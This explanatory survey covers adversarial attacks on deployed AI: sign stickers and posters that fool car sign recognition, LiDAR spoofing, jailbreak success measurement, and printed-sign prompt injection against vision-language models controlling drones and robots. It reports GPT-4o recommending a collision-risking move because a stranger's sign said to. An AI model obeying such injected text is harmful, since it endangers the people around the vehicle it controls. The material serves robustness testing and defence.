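# Inputs designed to fool deployed AI systems, and how robustness against them is tested

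## What it means to fool an AI system, and how robustness is measured

Many products contain a machine-learning model, a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Such models read traffic signs for cars, estimate website visitors' ages from their faces, and pick out spam for mail services. Some people have reason to make these models go wrong. A deceptive input is any input made to mislead an AI system, and robustness is how reliably the system still gives the right answer when it receives one.

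Deceptive inputs range from the highly technical to the homemade. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describe black and white stickers whose pattern an algorithm had computed to make a classifier misread road signs such as stop signs. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, took a photograph of a six-year-old and added stubble of the kind a child could draw with a marker. Four of the seven models they tested then put the child at 13 or older. Both the stickers and the stubble add a cue that the model relies on but a person would discount.

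### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, usually while a person would still get it right. Some researchers, including Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, apply the term to any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, even if it wasn't made by altering an existing one.

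Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal version of the narrower sense. Let x be an input with correct label y, let f be the model, and let D measure how far apart two inputs are. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

where ε is a small number that caps the size of the change. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel, so ε limits how much lighter or darker each pixel may become.

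Training adjusts a model to lower its loss L, a number that is large when the answer is badly wrong. The attacker works in the opposite direction: the model stays fixed, and the attacker looks for the x′ within distance ε that raises L the most. Averaging that worst loss over many inputs gives a measure of robustness:

average over (x, y) of [ the largest L(f(x′), y) among all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

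An ordinary test does not search for the input that causes the largest loss, so it can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. An exact search is usually too hard, so testers run an approximate attack and report the worst input it found. A better attack may find a worse one. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than their inventors had reported.

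They also object to the cap on the size of changes. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel hardly changes it for a person, but counts as a large change under the usual distance measures. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need an invisible alteration and found none. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign, for example, can cover it with a bag or knock it down. Carlini and colleagues accept that testing with small changes matches real threats poorly, but defend it by arguing that a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. If they are right, these tests can expose a weak model but give little assurance that a model is robust.

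In 2004 two groups of researchers showed that people could craft messages to get past the simple classifiers in spam filters, and Vassilev and colleagues trace related theory back to 1988. The subject took off in 2013, when two teams independently used optimisation to compute inputs that fool a classifier. One team, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that produced a wrong answer. When random noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, a network still classified about half of them correctly, while computed changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. A year later *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a method that needs only one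 step of calculation. One digit-reading network misread 89.4% of the images made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adversarial training, which means mixing such images into the training data with their correct labels, cut the error rate to 17.9%.

### Why learned models have such inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for many changes, each too small to notice, to add up to a large change in the output if they all push it the same way. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. Suppose there are n input values, the weights have average size m, and an attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction increases the sum. The sum then rises by ε × m × n. With 100,000 values, a change of 0.01 to each and weights of size 0.01 (invented figures), it rises by 10. If each change goes up or down at random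 instead, most of them cancel and the sum typically shifts by about 0.03.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the small changes that fool a model often alter patterns that really do help predict the label. The paper calls any quantity computed from the input a feature. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. Training for accuracy rewards only usefulness, so a model learns non-robust features, including patterns people cannot see, as readily as robust ones.

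In their main experiment, they altered training images very slightly until a standard model assigned each to a wrong class, then labelled each image with that class. To a person, the collection looks mislabelled. Yet a new model trained on it reached good accuracy on unaltered test images. The alterations must therefore have carried information about the classes that also holds in normal data.

On this definition, whether a feature is robust depends on what the attacker may change, so the definition covers the stubble as well as the stickers. Facial hair is good evidence of adulthood and remains so under a little pixel noise, but not when an attacker can draw it on with a marker pen.

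Brittle features do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite some that another researcher built without using them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular set of trained weights. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, emphasize how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting some of them overlap (superposition), and an attacker can nudge many overlapping features at once to activate the one they want. In toy models with 100 features and 20 internal units, more overlap made the models easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced overlap, and only by an indirect measure.

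The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) presents evidence from synthetic data that adversarial training makes a model drop its brittle features, so it has fewer features to represent. The paper still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

### Kinds of deceptive input

The stickers are a computed input, while the stubble is an improvised one. Research has concentrated on computed inputs because an algorithm can produce thousands of them and a formula can score them. Real attackers often don't use computed inputs. Vassilev and colleagues report a case in which attackers got past a commercial detector of phishing pages with cropped, masked or blurred images that showed no sign of optimisation.

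Attacks also differ in where the alteration happens. In a digital attack, the attacker sets the exact numbers that reach the model, for instance by editing an image file before uploading it. In a physical attack, the attacker changes an object or a face, and a camera then records it from some distance and angle in whatever light there is. A pattern that fools the model as an image file can therefore fail when it is printed and photographed.

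Attacks also differ in which part of the system they deceive. A false laser echo makes a car's sensor report an object that is not there, and every later stage may then work as designed. With the stickers, the camera records the sign accurately, but the model misclassifies it. A third kind of attack targets large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and read and write language. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a web page or document that an LLM reads while doing a task for someone else. The LLM may read every word correctly but act on the attacker's instructions as if they came from its user. The formal definition above does not fit this case well, because there is often no original input to stay close to and no single correct label.

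### Threat models

A claim that a system is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, can change and has the resources to try. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, nobody can design an experiment that would prove the claim false.

What counts as fooling a system depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Sometimes only one kind of error helps the attacker. For example, someone who writes a malicious program wants a detector to classify it as harmless, and gains nothing if the detector flags a harmless program as malicious.

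Access covers what the attacker can change and how freely. Gilmer and colleagues order the possibilities by how constrained the attacker is. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must keep it watchable, but can crop it or film it off a television, since the audience is on the attacker's side. A person trying to enter a guarded building under a false identity needs a disguise that looks like an ordinary face. A thief alone with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its camera. The budget covers money, skill, time and, in formal tests, the size limit ε. The statement should also include the number of tries, because attacking a phone that locks after five failures is a different problem from attacking a website that accepts uploads all day.

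Researchers distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can calculate how to change each input value. Black-box attackers have no access to the model's internals, but many can send it inputs and see its answers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries to fool a classifier. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights.

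An attacker who cannot query the target can still mount a transfer attack by developing the input on a stand-in model and then using it on the target. This works because models trained on similar data tend to learn similar brittle features, as Ilyas and colleagues point out, but success varies between models. Among the digit-reading networks that Szegedy and colleagues compared, inputs computed to fool one network every time caused an error rate of 20.3% in a network of similar design and 2.7% in one of a different design.

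Carlini and colleagues recommend testing against a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of any defence, on the old principle from cryptography that a design will not stay secret. A system that withstands such an attacker will withstand weaker ones, but the reverse does not hold. However, a transfer test may be a better measure of what a stranger can currently do to a closed commercial product. Results from the two tests can differ widely for the same system.

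### Rates and denominators

Accuracy on clean inputs is the share of unaltered inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker may alter the inputs within the limits of the threat model. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. For systems that control entry, the false accept rate is the share of unauthorized people who are let in, and the false reject rate is the share of authorized people who are kept out.

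Each of these measures is a fraction, and the denominator matters as much as the numerator. Suppose an invented age check is tested on 1,000 photographs, 500 of children under the limit and 500 of older people. On the unaltered photographs, the check refuses 400 children and wrongly admits 100. It admits 450 of the older people and wrongly refuses 50. Its clean accuracy is 85%, its false accept rate 20% and its false reject rate 10%. If someone then adds stubble to all 500 photographs of children, the check admits 200 of the 400 children it had refused and still admits the other 100.

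| What is counted | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Children the stubble got in, out of those refused before | 200 of 400 | 50% |
| Children the stubble got in, out of all children | 200 of 500 | 40% |
| All children now admitted, out of all children | 300 of 500 | 60% |
| Children the stubble got in, out of all photographs | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |

A careless writer could call any of these figures the attack success rate. The 50% measures the effect of the stubble alone, while the 60% is the false accept rate the operator would face if every child tried it. Accuracy over all 1,000 photographs falls from 85% to 65%, which sounds milder than either figure because half the photographs show people with no reason to cheat.

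Real results show the same spread. Sarridis and colleagues tested an age estimator called MiVOLO on photographs of children aged 6 to 12, with an age limit of 13. It correctly refused 80.4% of the children before stubble was added and 31.3% after. That result can be reported as a fall of 49 percentage points, a flip rate of 61% among children the model had first judged correctly, or a false accept rate of nearly 69%.

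The number of attacks counted as successful depends on who decides what counts as success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an LLM to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. One method that relied on translation succeeded 96.0% of the time when success meant that the reply contained no stock phrase of refusal. The figure was 2.7% when a second LLM judged whether the reply was a specific and convincing answer. Many of the replies had merely translated the request back into English. An attack that makes one model give a wrong output succeeds at component level, but it may fail at system level if other parts of the product prevent the whole product from doing the wrong thing.

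### Repeated tries

Most published rates describe a single try, or a fixed number of them, while a real attacker can often come back. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

For p = 1%, this gives about 10% over 10 tries and 63% over 100. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate 98% for 392 tries, the number allowed for one jailbreak method in an earlier study. That study reported 89% success for this method and 31% for a rival. But it counted a request as broken by the first method if any of 392 replies succeeded, while it allowed the rival only one reply per request, so the comparison could not show which method was better. The term "attack success rate" is misleading here because in this literature it usually means the share of goals reached,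 however many attempts each one took.

Repeating a request can by itself raise the measured success rate of an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 forbidden requests to an older open model, Llama 2, in plain wording with no jailbreak. With one reply to each request, their LLM judge found no successes. With 100 replies to each, it found at least one success for half of the requests. Some of those successes may be judging errors, because a single mislabeled reply among the 100 is enough to count a request as a success.

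The formula assumes that tries are independent, but real tries seldom are. Suppose the average success rate is 1% because one photograph in a hundred always fools the system and the rest never do. Then 100 tries with the same photograph succeed no more often than one. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, may do much better than the formula predicts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate LLM safety, therefore recommends that testers fix the number of tries in advance and report both the success rate per try and the cumulative rate.

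### The lab-to-field gap

The lab-to-field gap is the difference between an attack's success rate in a test and its success rate against the product in ordinary use. Few studies measure both. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that research tends to examine models alone, while practitioners run them inside larger systems. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) surveys studies of AI agents that use LLMs to search the web and write reports. Of those studies, 55.9% used simulated or offline material and 32.4% used the live web.

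A test can overstate or understate the danger to a deployed product. It can overstate the danger if the product has other components that catch the model's error, or if it limits the number of tries. Real attackers may also use a trick that the testers left out, or keep trying for longer, and then the test understates the danger. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found both problems in one set of experiments. When they tried published sticker attacks on commercial cars, the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Yet the stickers worked every time against certain functions in certain cars, in one case with an attack whose inventors had reported a transfer rate below 20%.

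## Altered and misleading signs on the road

Many cars on sale today have a forward-facing camera and software that reads traffic signs. Often the software only shows the driver the current speed limit or a warning. In more automated cars, its output can also affect speed and braking.

An attacker can try to cause three kinds of error. A misreading attack makes the software mistake one sign for another, such as a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A hiding attack makes it miss a sign that is there. A faking attack makes it report a sign that is not there, for example because a poster by the road contains a certain pattern. Published success rates for these attacks range from 0 to 100%, and much of the variation comes from what each research team tested and how it counted successes.

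### The stop-sign stickers

The black and white stickers described earlier come from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Until then, most adversarial examples were altered image files. Another group had tested altered signs on detectors, the models that find objects in a picture, and concluded that such attacks posed no practical threat.

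The method in the sticker study, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), searches for a single pattern that works on average over many photographs of the same sign. Some of the photographs show real changes in distance, angle and light, and the software adds artificial changes. The method also confines the pattern to a few patches that resemble graffiti, because drivers are used to ignoring graffiti on signs.

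The researchers ran a white-box attack on two classifiers they had trained themselves. One distinguished 17 common US signs and was right 91% of the time on ordinary test images. The other used a German collection of signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and was right 95.7% of the time. The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the classifier read the stop sign as one particular speed limit and had read a clean stop sign correctly from the same position. The second condition kept the classifier's ordinary mistakes from counting as successful attacks.

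The researchers first photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. Then they mounted a smartphone on a car, filmed while driving straight towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, and gave every tenth frame to the classifier. The stickers made the US classifier misread the sign as intended in all the stationary images and 84.8% of the drive-by frames. The figures for the German classifier were 80% and 87.5%.

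In these tests, a person drove while a phone recorded video, and the researchers cropped the sign out of each image by hand before giving it to a classifier. When they used a partly random crop instead, the classifiers gave the intended wrong label less often, averaging 70% for one and 60% for the other, but they still mislabeled 90% and 100% of the images, respectively. The tests did not use a car's own software, which also has to find the sign in the scene before classifying it. The same team later extended RP2 to a detector, which does both.

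Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to combine several frames before acting, perhaps by majority vote. A pattern that fools the classifier in 84.8% of frames would nearly always win such a vote. The success of an attack turned out to depend heavily on how cars combine frames.

### Printed signs and a production car

Two years later, a team at the car-electronics company Harman International tested a car already on the market. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes the team's attack as the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial classification system. The team could not inspect the car's model or feed it images directly, so it used its own classifiers to generate altered speed-limit signs and hoped that some would also fool the car.

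The researchers first guessed that fewer than 5% of the candidate signs would work. Printing hundreds of full-size signs to find those few would have been slow and expensive, so they added a cheaper test. They displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed the screen from various positions, and ran the photographs through a classifier that had not been used to compute the signs. About 100 candidates passed, and the team chose the final set from these by hand.

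The researchers then placed the printed signs among ordinary ones around a test track in the Negev desert. The car drove several laps at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour, in light that changed over the day, while they recorded its sign recognition output from the vehicle's internal network. Around 40% of the altered signs fooled the car, and those signs fooled it on almost every lap.

The 40% is the share of preselected signs that worked, not the share of all 1,500 candidates that would have worked or the chance that a given sign works on a given lap. A successful sign could be expected to fool that car nearly every time, while the other signs would nearly always fail.

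Whether an attack counts as a success also depends on the attacker's goal. Morgulis and colleagues counted a success when the car reported the false speed they had aimed for, or when its sign recognition froze for about a minute, which they had not expected and could not explain. They counted a failure when the car did not react to the altered sign at all, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable defence. But no reaction would be a success for an attacker who wants the car to miss a speed limit.

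The experiment showed that an attacker with no access to a commercial system could still fool it. The experiment used only one car and one family of signs, so it could not show how many cars were vulnerable.

### Four commercial vehicles

To investigate that question, Wang and colleagues tried published attacks on four commercial vehicle models, testing 30 combinations of attack, vehicle and two types of sign. The attack had no effect in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, which gives the overall success rate of 6.67% mentioned earlier.

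The 6.67% is an average, and no combination produced a rate near it, so it does not describe the risk to any particular car. In the affected models, a known attack reliably defeats sign recognition. For most other combinations, the same attacks are harmless. Testing another resistant vehicle would have lowered the average without making any car safer.

Some attacks fit their original model so closely that they transfer poorly to others, which probably explains part of the drop from the success rates in the original papers. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an older pattern, designed to make detectors report a stop sign, by digitally pasting it into 1,000 different scenes. The pattern fooled the detector it had been computed for in 98.6% of cases, but its success rate on seven other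 detectors ranged from 0.5% to 20.4%.

Wang and colleagues tested only transfer attacks, so an attacker might succeed more often than the low overall rate suggests. Someone who owned a car of the same model could try many signs on it and keep the ones that worked.

The study has other limits. It does not name the vehicles, so owners cannot tell from it whether theirs are affected, and other researchers cannot repeat the tests on the same models. It tested only a small sample of cars and signs, and the results are now dated because manufacturers change their software and newer attacks have appeared. The 6.67% also cannot be compared directly with the 84.8% for the original stickers, because the commercial tests used the later version of RP2, which was made for detectors.

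### Spatial memorization

Wang and colleagues identify another likely reason for the low rate, a design they call spatial memorization, which they found to be common in commercial systems. Once the software detects a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car passes the sign's location. This is useful in ordinary driving because the sign still applies when a lorry briefly blocks the view or glare spoils a few frames.

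The memory makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. As the car approaches, the software has a series of opportunities to detect the sign. A hiding attack must succeed at every one of them, because a single detection is enough to put the real sign into memory. A faking attack needs to succeed only once. Suppose that there are n opportunities, that they are independent, and that the attack succeeds with probability p at each. Then

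chance of hiding a real sign = p^n

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The second line is the formula for repeated tries again, with each view of the sign as one try. Over five opportunities, the two chances differ enormously:

| Success at each opportunity | Hiding succeeds | Faking succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | 99.97% |
| 95% | 77% | almost 100% |

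To hide a sign on nine approaches out of ten, an attack needs about a 98% chance of success at each of the five opportunities, because it must succeed at all of them. Faking a sign equally reliably requires only about a 37% chance at each, because one success is enough.

Successive camera frames resemble each other, so real opportunities are not independent. If all five succeeded or failed together, a 50% success rate per opportunity would give both kinds of attack a 50% chance. The chances for a real car lie somewhere between that case and the table's figures. However the opportunities are related, the chance of hiding a sign is at most the attack's success rate at its weakest point on the approach, and the chance of faking one is at least the rate at its strongest point.

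Most earlier studies reported the average share of frames or images in which an attack worked, which hides this difference. Wang and colleagues therefore devised two system-level scores that account for the memory: SysHA for hiding attacks, and SysAA for "appearing" attacks, their term for faking. When they re-examined earlier work with these scores, some results contradicted the original papers' claims. By design, a hiding attack's score is at most its average success rate over the approach, while an appearing attack's score is at least its average.

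A rough calculation with the original stickers gives an idea of the size of the correction. They caused the intended misreading in 84.8% of drive-by frames. If a single correct reading is enough to store the stop sign, and the readings are independent, the stickers would get through five readings about 44% of the time and ten readings about 19% of the time. Under the majority vote that Eykholt and colleagues had in mind, the same 84.8% would mean near-certain success. (The calculation is slightly unfair to the stickers, since some of the remaining frames may have received a different wrong label.)

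For attacks that fake a sign, accounting for the car's memory instead raises the success rate. Ma and colleagues printed a poster designed to pass for a stop sign and filmed it at night. A detector reported a stop sign in only 47.8% of the frames, but five independent opportunities at that rate would give a 96% chance of at least one detection. With the car's memory taken into account, the researchers put the poster's success rate at 100%.

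The effect of an attack involving a stop sign depends partly on when the software detects the sign. If the software first reports a fake sign from a few metres away, the detection may come too late to change what the car does. An attack that hides a real sign only has to work until the car can no longer stop in time, because detecting the sign after that is of little use. A good system-level test therefore has to record when the software detects a sign as well as whether it does.

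### Newer attacks and what they measured

The poster comes from an attack called DiffSign, which produced the strongest recent result on real cars. Ma and colleagues used a program that generates images from written descriptions to design posters that look like street art or advertising but that sign-recognition software mistakes for a traffic sign. An attacker could hang one on a billboard or the back of a van, and would not have to touch a real sign.

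In outdoor tests at distances of up to 30 metres, detectors reported the intended sign in 83.3% of frames overall. The fake stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames on a sunny day but fewer than half at night. The fake speed limit worked in more than 96% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night.

The team then drove two production cars of different brands past the posters. One of the cars did not recognise stop signs, so the researchers used a fake speed limit of 5 kilometres per hour and, on the other car, a fake warning about children crossing. They put the posters ahead of the car or off to the side and made ten passes for each scenario. An experimenter in the back seat watched the displays and counted a success whenever the fake sign appeared. After each pass, the team moved the car away so that a remembered sign could not be counted twice. The fake signs appeared in 97% of passes.

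This does not contradict the 6.67% that Wang and colleagues found. DiffSign is a newer attack that transfers between models much better than older ones. All of its tests on production cars also involved faking, which spatial memorization makes easier. The 97% would be little evidence of how often a sticker could hide a real stop sign from the same cars.

If the driver controls the speed, a false limit of 5 kilometres per hour on the dashboard is mostly a nuisance. It becomes dangerous if the car slows down by itself on a fast road. The tests on production cars did not measure braking, so the researchers tested it in a simulator, running each attack ten times. The simulated car stopped for the DiffSign poster in every run and never stopped for the older attacks. The researchers attribute this to the distance at which each attack is recognised. In an outdoor comparison, a detector recognised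 their poster from 30 metres away but an older pattern only from about 15 metres, a distance that a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers in just over a second.

The posters were imperfectly disguised. Of 121 people who looked at pictures of the various attacks, 21% thought DiffSign's showed a real traffic sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. The attack requires that people not mistake the poster for a sign, and most would not. But only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life. All but one of the older attacks scored lower. The exception, which 63% found plausible, contained the word "STOP", and most people recognised it as a stop sign.

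Much recent work still tests models only in isolation. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) puts the altered areas along the edges of a sign and reports a success rate of close to 80% against a model whose details the attacker knows. Its physical test used signs printed on A4 paper, which are much smaller than real ones. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed a patch on two detectors at once so that it would work better on others. On one large set of everyday photographs, three detectors averaged 28.3% on a standard accuracy score with this patch, 32.1% with an older one and 54.2% with a plain grey square. They give example pictures but no success rate for printed patches in real scenes, and they did not test a production car.

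It is hard to predict from results like these how a car will behave. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a component miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the vehicle. The complete system also included planning, control and tracking, which follows objects from frame to frame. These later stages can compensate for a missed detection, as a memory for signs can, but they can also pass on a false detection, as DiffSign's simulated stops show.

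None of these studies reports a case in which someone used a computed sticker, sign or poster maliciously on a public road. The researchers made and placed the signs in these tests. One possible reason is that an attacker can instead cover a stop sign or knock it down, which, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, works on people as well as on software. That argument is weaker for faking, because a poster that looks like an advertisement leaves the real signs in place and gives human drivers little cause for alarm. Ma and colleagues also argue that putting up such a poster need not break traffic rules.

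### Printed words and vision-language models

A newer kind of attack uses plain words instead of the patterns described above, which mean nothing to a person. It works on vision-language models, which are LLMs that take images as well as text. Researchers have begun to use these models to control robots, drones and experimental cars, hoping that their broad general knowledge will help them cope better with situations missing from their training data. Because such a model can read, it can also act on a sentence that a stranger has printed on a board, which is indirect prompt injection through a physical sign instead of a web page.

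Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, studied the problem in three tasks:

- A drone had to make an emergency landing and choose between an empty rooftop and a crowded one. The attacker put a sign on the crowded roof.
- A driving system called DriveLM examined pictures from six cameras, answered a series of questions about them and picked an action. The attacker held up a sign that told the car to do something unsafe, such as driving on while pedestrians were crossing.
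- A drone-tracking system called CloudTrack had to find a particular police car. The attacker put a false label on a civilian car.

The two drone tasks used simulated scenes, while the driving task used photographs from a public collection. The researchers tested two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller open model InternVL2.5. Their attack is an automatic search that first looks for effective wording and then adjusts the sign's appearance. It is a black-box attack, but the researchers assume that the attacker knows the operator's instructions to the model, which may not be true in practice.

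The search used one set of images, and the researchers tested the finished signs on others. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted on these new images.

| Task | Model | Without a sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 71.4% |
| Drone landing | InternVL2.5 | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
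| Drone tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 91.0% |
| Drone tracking | InternVL2.5 | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL2.5 chose the wrong driving action in a third of cases with no sign present, and the sign raised that share by only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made very few mistakes without a sign, so the signs caused nearly all of its wrong answers in the last column. Burbano and colleagues suggest that the signs carried over to new images better with GPT-4o because it reads text better.

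The study's best-known figure is a 95.5% success rate for drone tracking, which appears in the paper's introduction and in *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, an article from the researchers' own university, UC Santa Cruz. The paper's detailed results are a little lower, at 92.0% and 92.5% for the two models on the images used in the search. For the landing task, the article gives a success rate of 68.1%, while the paper's introduction gives 72.8%.

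Wording mattered more than appearance, but appearance also made a difference. In the landing task with GPT-4o, well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, and improving the sign's appearance raised this to 72.8%. Poorly chosen words succeeded only 6.3% of the time, however well the sign was designed. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English could also mislead the driving system, so people nearby might not understand them.

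The three tasks test more than one weakness. In the driving task, the sign displays a command, and a sensible system should not obey a command on a stranger's sign. The signs in the tracking and landing tasks give false information about a car and a roof. A human searcher might also be fooled by a civilian car with a police label. The landing case is more troubling because the pictures contained the evidence needed to reject the sign.

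To test whether the landing attack still worked with a moving camera, the researchers ran it in a flight simulator with two rooftops, one clear and one covered in debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when a sign was placed there. The runs followed the same flight path, but height, angle and light changed along the way.

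They also built a physical test with a small robotic car in a university corridor. A second robot stood in its way, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers printed signs telling the car to proceed and placed them either on the second robot or beside it. With GPT-4o in control, the rate of wrong commands rose from 4.3% without a sign to 87.8% with a sign on the second robot and 92.5% with one beside it. For InternVL2.5, it rose from 17.4% to 54.3% and 42.1%, respectively. These rates measure wrong commands in response to photographs taken by the car's camera under different conditions, not collisions.

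GPT-4o's written explanations suggest how this happens. In one case, the model described the robot in front, noted that moving forward could cause a collision, and then recommended moving forward because the sign suggested it was safe. The model had identified the obstacle correctly but gave the printed text more weight, so better object detection alone would not correct this kind of error.

Simple defences have drawbacks. A vehicle that ignored all written text would also ignore temporary notices and the hand-held signs of road workers. Accepting instructions only from verified sources can work in a closed setting such as a household, but nobody can register in advance everyone who may need to direct traffic at an accident. Burbano and colleagues argue that the system must judge whether an instruction suits the surroundings and the task. They propose research into filters, further training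 and provable protection, but did not test any of them.

Their experiments differed in several ways from tests on a production car. DriveLM, a research system, made its decisions from stored photographs, so a wrong answer could not change what the cameras recorded next. The physical vehicle was a small robot in a corridor. Both models date from 2024 and had no special training for these tasks. The researchers defend this choice by noting that some commercial vehicles allow off-the-shelf models. They doubt that training a model for driving would remove the weakness unless the training also included attacks, but they leave that test for future work. They also did not try their signs on a complete driving system in which other sensors or fixed safety rules could overrule the language model. Alvaro Cardenas, a professor who co-led the work, told UC Santa Cruz that vision-language models will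 probably play a major part in future robots, so the team wants to find such weaknesses before the robots are widely used.

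## False laser echoes aimed at driverless cars

Besides altering signs, an attacker can make a car's sensor produce false data before any software interprets the scene. Most research on this concerns attacks on LiDAR (light detection and ranging), known as LiDAR spoofing. LiDAR measures distance with invisible laser pulses, and nearly all robotaxi services use it.

### How a false echo moves a point

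A LiDAR unit fires a short pulse of laser light and times how long the reflection takes to come back. The light travels out and back, so

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). An echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds comes from an object 30 metres away, because the light has travelled there and back. If a false echo arrives 100 nanoseconds later than the real one, the unit places the object at 45 metres, and if it arrives 100 nanoseconds earlier, at 15 metres.

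The unit repeats this measurement in thousands of directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional map made of dots. An object detector then searches the cloud for groups of points that look like cars or people.

An attacker fires laser pulses into the car's lidar unit. Many units keep only the strongest return from each direction, so a strong false pulse replaces the real echo. The attacker can move a point nearer or farther along the beam by changing when the pulse arrives, but can't move it sideways.

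To add an object, the attacker moves enough points to form, for example, the back of a car. To remove a real object, the attacker scatters its points at random or moves them so close to the sensor that the software discards them as unreliable. Because both attacks give the object detector false measurements, even a perfect detector would report a car if the false points matched those of a real one, and would miss a pedestrian who left no points.

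### The first demonstrations

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, worked indoors with a Velodyne VLP-16, a spinning lidar sensor with 16 lasers. They could reliably place about 60 false points, while a real car can produce a thousand. They added the false points to recordings from roads in California and ran the result through Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system.

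The researchers first tried the points as recorded, at 100 angles and in 100 random shapes, but Apollo never reported an obstacle. They then used full knowledge of the detector to compute where the points should go. With 60 points, about 75% of attempts produced a false obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead.

A few false points were enough partly because Apollo flattened the point cloud into a grid and lost height information. The detector then grouped the false points with ordinary reflections from the road. In one case, 20 false points became an obstacle of 283 points.

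In Apollo's simulator, a false obstacle made the car brake from 43 kilometres per hour to a stop within a second. The simulator did not model the car's physics and assumed the car moved exactly as planned. The study also left open whether an attacker could place points so precisely in practice, whether other LiDAR units were equally vulnerable, and whether anyone could keep a laser aimed at a moving car.

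Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, began to address the last question while studying how to remove objects. They again used a VLP-16, with the attacking device up to 10 metres away. With the LiDAR on a car moving at 5 kilometres per hour, they removed 90% of an obstacle's points 92.7% of the time. The resulting crashes took place only in a simulator.

### Older and newer sensors

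Almost all of the early work used the VLP-16 LiDAR. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) examined nine LiDAR models, three from 2016–2017 and six from 2019–2021. Using better optics and electronics, they placed more than 6,000 false points on the VLP-16 from 2 to 10 metres away. Imitating a car just ahead takes about 2,000 points, so an attacker could now fake one directly without exploiting a weakness in the detector.

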